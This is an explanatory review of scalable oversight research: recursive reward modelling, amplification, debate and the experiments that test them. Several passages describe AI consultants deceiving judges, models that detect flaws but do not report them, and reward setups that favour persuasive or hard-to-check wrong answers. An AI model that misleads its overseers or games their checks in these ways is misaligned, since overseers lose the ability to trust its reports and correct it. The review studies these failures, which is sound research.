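Its main example is a model that writes fantasy novels. A person would take far too long to read and grade every draft, so assistants summarise the plot, follow each character's development, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. These jobs are all easier than writing a novel. The person first trains the assistants with ordinary human feedback, then uses their reports to grade the novel-writing model. Once trained, that model could help to evaluate something harder. In general, model *k* − 1 helps a person to train model *k*, and the person does a smaller share of the evaluation each time.

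The proposal depends on evaluation being easier than doing the task. It supports this assumption by comparing tasks to problems in the class NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly, such as finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. The comparison offers weaker support than it seems to, because evaluators often want to know whether work is the best available, and there is no known quick way to check that a round trip is the shortest possible.

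The proposal treats yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging an answer to one is about as hard as producing it. The proposed remedy is to ask for an explanation as well, on the grounds that explanations are usually easier to check than to write. That seems right for short explanations, but much less certain for long ones written to persuade.

The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks the novel for plagiarism, a novelist that copies a good book will get excellent marks. The developers could ask one model to propose a list of things to check and another to look for omissions, which is slightly adversarial, as debate is. Mistakes in one generation of assistants could also cause larger mistakes in the next. The proposal leaves this problem open, but suggests using several assistants at once or training them to look for such mistakes. If each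 generation reliably corrected the errors of the last, people could trust the whole series by the same reasoning as in a proof by induction.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* treats its method as a form of iterated amplification that rewards good results instead of using imitation. When a model learns to imitate an expert's steps, people can see how the expert reached the answer, but the model may be limited by how well the expert reasons. A model that learns from graded results can find methods that no expert would think of, but some of those may fool the grader.

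### One tree, two ways through it

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Both methods aim to get the answer that a huge tree of sub-questions would produce, without anyone having to work through the tree. They are also related in theory. PSPACE is the class of problems that a judge can settle by watching a debate between perfect players, and it can also be defined in terms of questions that split into sub-questions for a limited number of levels.

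A person working by hand through the tree with ten branches and four levels would have to answer 10,000 small questions at the bottom and combine ten answers 1,111 times. A debate narrows the dispute as it did with the invoices, except that Alice splits each disputed answer into ten parts instead of two. The judge checks one set of ten at each level and one small question at the bottom.

| Method | Small questions the person settles | Combinations the person makes or checks | Total |
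|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tree by hand | 10,000 | 1,111 | 11,111 |
| Debate | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Amplification, with fully trained helpers | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The judge does about 2,200 times less work than someone working through the whole tree, but still has to read 40 of Alice's sub-answers. Only the judge saves this work, because Bob still has to know which answer is wrong.

Amplification seems to take even less work, but the single combination in the table is only the last step. Before that step, the person, or the model that imitates the person, must spend many rounds training the helpers on questions from lower in the tree. The person also relies on ten answers that nobody is attacking. The person has to notice if one of them is wrong, whereas in a debate Bob wins by pointing out the error.

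According to Irving and colleagues, debate requires that lying is harder than refuting a lie, while amplification requires that lying is harder than questioning a lie, when a human or a model imitating one chooses the questions. This can seriously handicap amplification if there are hundreds of possible questions and only one would reveal the problem. Debate can also be much shorter. To find the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs, amplification needs a tree with ten levels. A debate needs only two statements, because if Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one.

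One advantage of amplification over debate is that the helpers have no side to defend. Christiano and colleagues note that an independent copy of the model answers each sub-question, whereas a debater's answers all have to support that debater's case. Irving and colleagues suggested training the model that asks the questions to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would remove most of debate's advantage and turn amplification into something close to a debate. Neither method can improve on the tree itself, so if people would make the same mistake at every branch, getting through the tree faster would still produce the same wrong answer.

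### The defining features

The decomposition proposals have four features to look for in later experiments:

1. Each step needs little context. A worker or helper can do its part without understanding the whole problem.
2. The model trains repeatedly on amplified answers. Splitting a question once to get a better answer is only one step of the loop, unless the model then learns from that answer and helps with the next round.
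3. Errors do not compound. Voting, cross-checking or some other correction keeps mistakes from growing as they pass from one level or generation to the next.
4. Help with evaluation grows with the model. As the model takes on harder tasks, the assistants that help people to grade it also become more capable.

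## What happened when decomposition was tried?

Language models in 2018 were too weak to split up hard questions, so Ought first tested the factored cognition hypothesis on people.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in late 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that are solved by writing short programs. The first player read the problem, wrote notes and code for ten minutes, then left. A player who had not seen the work continued from those notes and code for ten more minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer. One of the simpler problems was to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player alone would need 20 to 90 minutes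 per problem.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Only 25 of the problems had more than five players. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for ten minutes each, or almost seven hours in total. They made real progress, but one line of the code contained a bug that none of them found in their ten minutes.

One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task that anyone could do without understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

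Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, and they had not compared the two rigorously. Goldhaber later added that the problems, the teams or the software could each have been to blame. In an important departure from the proposal, the relay's players could see the whole problem and everyone's notes, though they were short of time. In 2019 Ought moved to software called Mosaic, which arranged questions in a tree and showed each worker a single sub-question.

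### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought then tried a narrower task, in which people only had to check an argument that someone else had already split into steps. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders et al., Ought, 2020) reports the results. An expert working for Ought read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and argued for the claim in either case. A short argument consisted of quotations from the review. A longer one had sub-claims supporting the main claim, with quotations supporting each sub-claim. A different expert added quotations that undermined each step.

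The judges had not read the review, and each judgement covered one step of the argument. One judge might see a sub-claim with the quotations for and against it and estimate how likely the sub-claim was to be true. Another might see the main claim and estimate how likely it would be if all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

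| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Even these modest figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data, and did so separately for each row. Three other ways of combining them gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing false claims. Ought called the method "brittle in its current form". Ought had not shown that the longer arguments worked better than the short ones, although some judges of the longer arguments had more text to read.

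The researchers examined the nine false claims that passed under one way of combining judgements. In eight, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. Details across the review, such as a character having finished college, made that clear, but no single 200-character quotation did. The expert writing the rebuttal could only quote, so could not point out that evidence was missing.

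The quotation-only rule would be easy to change, and Ought planned to let rebuttals make claims of their own. Stopping judges from overlooking missing evidence would be harder, because decomposition deliberately keeps every worker from seeing the whole text, and a judge who has never seen the review does not know what an argument has left out.

### Summarising a book from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried decomposition with a language model rather than people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's strongest model, to summarise whole novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, and the model could read only about 1,500 words at once. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it.

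A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. The model also saw its summaries of earlier parts, to keep the story connected.

Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries. OpenAI used these comparisons for ordinary RLHF. Training started with passages near the beginning of each book. Once those summaries were reasonable, labellers moved on to summaries of summaries, for which they read the model's lower-level summaries instead of the book. Each job took about 10 to 15 minutes, which is over 50 times quicker than reading and summarising a book. People were using the model's earlier work to grade its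 later work, as in the recursive reward modelling proposal.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got the same scores but averaged much higher. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

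The ratings for whole books were lower than those for any individual step. This is to be expected, because labellers were told to grade each summary only against the text that the model had been given. If a lower-level summary contained a mistake, the model could get a high grade by repeating it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand. This clearly means a dance in the context of the chapter, but not in the passage alone, so the model wrote "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level could not catch the error. Wu and colleagues thought it would help to let labellers consult the book, but the models could not process enough text at once to do the same.

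They also described how the summary of a whole book could miss a central theme even if every summary was faithful to the text it covered, a problem that better checking would not solve. For example, a novel may show resentment building through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

Training at the higher levels brought no clear benefit. A model trained on only one group of opening passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. One possibility was that incoherent lower-level summaries made the labellers' job harder, since labellers agreed with each other less when the input was incoherent. That would be a problem for iterated amplification, which needs each round to produce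 better material for the next.

This experiment tested whether a model can combine parts, but not whether it can choose the right parts, because a fixed rule split the text. Moving the cuts between passages noticeably changed the final summaries. OpenAI also never trained the model to summarise a book in one step, which the amplification loop would require.

Nested arithmetic shows more clearly how errors build up. The research group EleutherAI compared GPT-3's direct answers with those the model reached one operation at a time.

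| Levels of nesting | Correct when answering directly | Correct when working step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Splitting the problem helped greatly at every level, but with three levels the answer was still usually wrong. Current models make far fewer arithmetic errors.

### Questions about scientific papers

Ought's next project used language models to answer questions about research papers for Elicit, its research assistant. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) describes a method that resembles debugging. A developer starts with two steps, such as finding the most relevant paragraph and answering from it. They run these steps on papers for which the correct answers are known, use a record of every step to find the one that failed, then split or rewrite that step and try again.

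| Question | Number of test answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

When the first version missed a placebo, it was usually because it had picked the wrong paragraph. The final version asked about every paragraph and combined the answers. It also listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any had received a placebo, but this step hardly helped. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, although it could describe the placebo only 10% of the time.

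Some of the improvement came from changes other than splitting the task. On the language-processing papers, selecting better paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and showing the model some expert answers raised it to 69%. Reppert and colleagues say that their decompositions helped mostly by getting the model to make better use of long documents. This benefit matters less now that models can read a whole paper at once and find the relevant parts more reliably.

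The most useful result for oversight is that the developer could see which step had failed. But the developer always had the right answer to compare with, so the project does not show that someone without it could have found the mistakes. Reppert and colleagues also expected training on final results to "eventually crush" supervised reasoning steps on performance unless developers built much better tools for supervising those steps.

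They also cite Press and colleagues, who found that when language models answered every sub-question correctly, they still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. A supervisor who checked only the sub-answers would have missed these errors.

### Do hard problems split into independent parts?

Critics of amplification see results like these as signs of a basic limit. They argue that people can solve hard problems together only when they share most of the context. Ten engineers can design a better electric car than one, but they have to keep explaining things to each other. The cheapest fix for an overheating battery might be a software change, and nobody will think of it if the battery team knows only about batteries. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would do much worse than the ten.

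The critics accept that some work divides very well, as it does in factories. But a general method of supervision requires almost every problem to be divisible, along with every sub-problem that results. A single part that nobody can split without losing something important may ruin the answer.

Defenders reply that human organisations are a poor guide, since copies of one model have no office politics. The critics answer that well-meaning people in small companies still struggle to coordinate, because it is hard to know what someone else needs. They also worry that the most persuasive messages would be the ones to reach the top of a large tree of workers. For example, if one worker sends back an urgent but mistaken warning, others may pass it on.

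Defenders and critics also disagree about the effect of size. If each copy can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification correspond roughly to an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Defenders think such an organisation could use methods that no human organisation can. Critics reply that organisations usually become less effective as they grow. The critics' argument is stronger, because nobody has described what the extra workers would do differently.

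The defenders' best argument is that people must each be taught an elaborate way of working, whereas developers could teach it to a model once and then copy the model. At least one prominent critic accepts this and thinks that researchers should test such methods on people first. The relay did not test them, because its players had little chance to develop shared habits. Its results also do little to settle the dispute, since at least one defender had predicted before any games that the players would fail at the harder problems, and guessed that one problem might need 1,500 turns.

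The book summaries are somewhat better evidence for the critics because they show what a model misses when it sees only part of a story, but the splitting was crude. A reader who could ask "what is happening in this scene?" would have avoided the mistake about the marriage proposal. It is harder to think of a question that would reveal the slowly growing resentment, unless the reader already suspected it.

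### Critics that help people grade

Recursive reward modelling avoids part of this objection because only the evaluation has to be broken into parts. A person grading a report does not need to rebuild it from sub-answers if an assistant can point out its worst mistake. Written critiques from a model, a simpler form of help, are used much more widely than full decomposition.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise short summaries that answered a question about a passage. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, including some in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

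The paper also compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could say what was wrong. For example, a model might give a summary a low score because it names the wrong culprit, yet write a critique that mentions only a clumsy phrase, leaving the reader unaware of the real mistake. Saunders and colleagues found that the models were better at detecting flaws than at stating them, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a flaw the assistant detects helps people only if the assistant tells them about it.

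OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), applied the idea to code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the critic had known mistakes to find. OpenAI then trained the critic with RLHF. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

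CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The human reviewers helped only because they could tell real bugs from imaginary ones. A reviewer who cannot follow the code would have to trust the critic, and training would then reward critiques that merely sound right.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) later proposed adding more levels of critique, on the theory that a critique of a critique may be easier to judge than the critique itself. OpenAI has used the method in an automatic code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) explains that OpenAI accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. Other researchers have put critics inside debates, where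 a second model can respond to them.

### Finishing the work and checking it

Splitting up tasks has become routine in AI products. In Anthropic's research tool, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans the search and gives parts of it to several sub-agents, which work at the same time and report back. The lead agent then writes the answer. This looks like one level of the tree that amplification uses, except that a model takes the person's place.

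The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test, but used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the amount of text agents processed explained 80% of the variation in their scores. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from processing more text, which is a good reason to divide up a search.

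None of these figures measures whether a weaker supervisor could find the errors. Ought's film-review experiment tested this by giving people a finished argument in pieces and seeing whether they could spot a false claim. They often could not, even though each piece was very short. In a modern research system, a sub-agent's share of the work might be reading 30 web pages, which is far too much to check quickly. Even checking every share would not be enough, since Hirsch and colleagues found that most errors in one such system began with the orchestrator.

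An invented example shows how reports can become more accurate while their errors become harder to catch. Suppose a single agent writes 100 reports and gets 60 right. Its reports cite few sources, so a reviewer catches half of the 40 wrong ones. A team of agents also writes 100 reports and gets 80 right, but it cites so many sources that the reviewer catches only two of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong but caught | Wrong and missed |
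|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Team of agents | 80 | 2 | 18 |

The team is clearly better at research, and a customer would be right to prefer it. But the reviewer now catches 10% of errors, down from 50%. If the developers trained the team on this reviewer's approval, they would reward it almost as much for a wrong report as for a right one.

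## Does debate help human judges?

Researchers at New York University began publishing experiments with human judges in 2022. Their early results were discouraging, but most later studies have found that people judge better after a debate than after hearing one adviser who may have been assigned the wrong answer. The improvement is largest when the debaters can quote a text that the judge cannot see. Debate has a much weaker record when compared with an adviser who chooses which answer to defend.

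### Arguments about a story

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, usually science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A question counts as hard if most readers got it wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the story, but every reader with unlimited time got it right. Experimenters keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The format suits debate because there is an answer key, the story is too long to fit into the debate, and nobody can work out the plot of an obscure story from general knowledge.

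In one story, an alien ship has captured some humans, and the question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters because they wanted the captives in good condition. The writer defending the right answer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

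In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for one answer or the other. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations, and writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

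The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. They typically took 57 seconds with the arguments, only three seconds longer than with the quotations alone, so many probably paid the arguments little attention. The two writers had also worked independently, so neither had responded to the other's arguments.

Later that year, the same group added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, the better-performing half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the scoring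 encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, they were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

These results count against debate only for judges who can look at the evidence themselves. But they also raise doubt about later successes, because people benefited from quotations chosen by someone who had read the story, but not from the arguments built on those quotations.

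### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. The debaters could read all of it, and software marked their quotations as genuine. They had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debating team, both debated and judged. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Before a debate, judges nearly always thought the two answers were about equally likely to be correct.

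Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and the debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story. Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues point to three changes that may explain why debate now helped. Debaters always had to expect another reply, which made lying riskier. Judges could ask about whatever confused them, and they had to rely on what the debaters told them because they could not skim the story.

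The comparison had also changed. The earlier studies tested whether arguments add anything to a quick look at the story and some well-chosen quotations, while the 2023 study tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one who is lying half the time, so the findings can both be true. No judge in the 2023 study saw quotations without arguments, which makes it unclear how much of the ten-point gain came from the arguments and how much from having an honest person choose some of the evidence.

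The result was only just statistically significant, and the consultancies began months after the debates, with a partly different group of people. But the judges' scores also favour debate. Each judge gave a probability for each answer and received a score:

S = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who calls it 50–50 and stops at once scores −1. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3, so the score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so with a consultant they did worse on average than if they had answered 50–50 at once.

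Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not make judges more accurate, as they were right 78% of the time with two GPT-4 debaters and 80% with one GPT-4 consultant. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. An opponent adds little if the judge can already recognize the lie. GPT-4 was also a poor debater that often repeated itself. 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for people.

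In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues infer that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. However, judges got only about 24 debates wrong, and a more skilled liar might find tactics that these students did not. Obfuscated arguments had been a problem in earlier human debates about physics problems, but they were not a significant problem in these debates about stories.

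### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that AI debaters did help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used the same kind of stories, again hidden from the judge. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo using best-of-16 sampling, in which the model writes 16 versions of each argument and another model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and each transcript had at most 900 words, whether from two debaters or one consultant.

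The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, selecting them for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. It did not consider their accuracy, because a real overseer would have no answer key. The AI judge was GPT-4 Turbo without access to the story, so it was as capable as the debaters but had less information.

| What the judge had | Human judges right | AI judge right |
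|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% (published figure) | 92.5% |

Human judges of a debate did almost as well as people who had read the story. They did equally well whether or not they could ask questions, which is surprising, because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. The judges' confidence was also a useful guide to when they might be wrong. Keeping only the verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident would leave 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those would be right.

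People judging AI consultants were about as accurate in this study (78%) as in the 2023 study (80%), while people judging AI debaters were ten points more accurate than before. Better debaters are the most likely explanation, although the judges and questions also differed. The most common cause of a wrong verdict was still a weak case from the honest side, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

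The finding in the paper's title comes from AI judges. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, using different amounts of sampling and revision. They ran a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used in chess. If two players have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, then

chance that player 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Each debater also got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. If the first rating is 100 points higher than the second, a judge should pick the right answer 64% of the time when the debater argues against a copy of itself. With a gap of 200 points, the figure is 76%.

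Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger gap between their ratings when arguing for the correct answer and when arguing for the incorrect one. Khan and colleagues also had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, extra sampling helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so the judge was wrong more often. The ratings measure only how often the judge is persuaded and need no answer key, so a developer could in principle train debaters on them and hope that the judge's answers become more accurate.

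This experiment does not give enough support for that hope. The best predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was the language model it used, so differences in persuasiveness partly reflected differences in capability. Choosing the best of 16 arguments also puts far less pressure on the judge than training the debaters would. All the debaters came from models whose earlier training had encouraged honesty. Khan and colleagues also expect this kind of debate to fail without verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

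### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have no strong feelings about the plot of a forgotten science-fiction story, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Holding mainstream views isn't enough to judge such claims correctly. For example, someone who believes that masks work may still not know whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

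Two copies of GPT-4o debated, or one acted as a consultant, for three rounds. Each condition produced 448 judgements.

| Judges' views | Right before and after consultancy | Right before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Among people with mainstream views, debate beat consultancy by 15 points, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made their answers less accurate. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of their final answers were right. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not statistically significant.

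The AI advisers had reference sources that the judges did not see, so the study did not test a capability gap alone. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges, so the human results cover only COVID-19. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges instructed to take on a person's background and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with about 70% for both human judges and AI judges without such instructions.

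In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues removed the hidden sources, so the debaters relied on their existing knowledge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. The study collected 507 human judgements in five experiments, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

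Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific ones, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and gave up. The ban is the true answer, but it makes little sense to someone who thinks that reliable supersonic aircraft were never built. Carro and colleagues wanted about half the participants to start with the true general belief and half with the false one. If everyone had started with the true belief, a high final score might only have reflected what they already knew, but some participants had to start with it to test whether debate also talks people out of the truth. The groups were usually close to equal, and where they were not, a program dropped people at random from the larger group.

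The main result comes from the 92 people who answered the same specific question before and after a debate.

| General belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 29 (61.7%) | 33 (70.2%) |
| False | 45 | 9 (20.0%) | 20 (44.4%) |
| All | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is a real improvement, because 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way. But 57.6%, or 53 of 92 people, is low for a question with two options. If all 92 had guessed at random, they would have done at least that well about 9% of the time. Those who began with the false general belief were still wrong more often than right. A developer who used these verdicts as training rewards would have rewarded the wrong side in 42% of the debates.

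Consultancy did not help. Among 80 other people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. This does not prove that debate is better, because the consultancy group started ten points higher and had less room to improve. With groups this small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could also easily be chance. Carro and colleagues tested the change within each group but did not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

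### Several judges

Carro and colleagues got their best human results by combining verdicts. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, so that the members of each group had read about the same subtopic. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

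Part of this gain comes from the arithmetic of majority voting. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. Voting therefore exaggerates any improvement that starts below half and ends above it. The higher final accuracy is still useful, and voting takes little effort. People who discussed the debate in small groups became more confident but no more accurate, going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

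Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their results.

The researchers therefore instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly stuck to its assigned belief, and when that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These judges may have kept their beliefs only because they were instructed to, so this is weak evidence about how an AI judge would handle its own mistake.

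Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even without that requirement, an outvoted copy gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, but a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Discussion helped panels of seven that mixed models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels varied both at once, so either could be responsible for the gain.

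### An adviser who chooses a side

Open consultancy is a harder baseline for debate to beat, because the adviser chooses which answer to defend and is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple forms of help improve on open consultancy. The questions came from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on three quarters of them, and they told participants that it was right most of the time.

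In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with a model. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a debate with one round and no replies. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with AI judges in 2024.

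The second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question checking them online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten people who worked without AI help also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

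After doing their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A search that confirms one minor detail can make the whole answer seem more reliable. Someone overseeing a famous and usually reliable model may have the same bias before reading any of the debate.

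Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chat assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Participants in the trial may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the assistant's answers on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

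In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser. The newer human results from Carro and colleagues do not change this, because they, like Rahman and colleagues, assigned the consultant an answer instead of letting it choose. Neither of the simple methods that failed was a full debate, so whether debate can beat open consultancy in this setting remains an open question.

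The question also becomes harder to answer as models improve. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be too. Debate can improve on that by at most five percentage points, and only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. A study would need thousands of judgements to measure such a small difference reliably. Testing only questions that the adviser often gets wrong would require fewer judgements, provided the judges didn't know how the experimenters had chosen the questions.

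## Does debate help weaker AI judges?

AI judges cost far less than people, so researchers can use them to test debate on many more kinds of question. In the experiments below, the researchers instructed existing models to debate but did not train them to.

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could quote an article that the judge could not see. In another five, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. These five covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science. The ninth used college-level questions with pictures that both the debaters and the judge could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, the weakest being Gemma 7B, a small open model.

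Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. But consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged, and direct answering was harder to beat.

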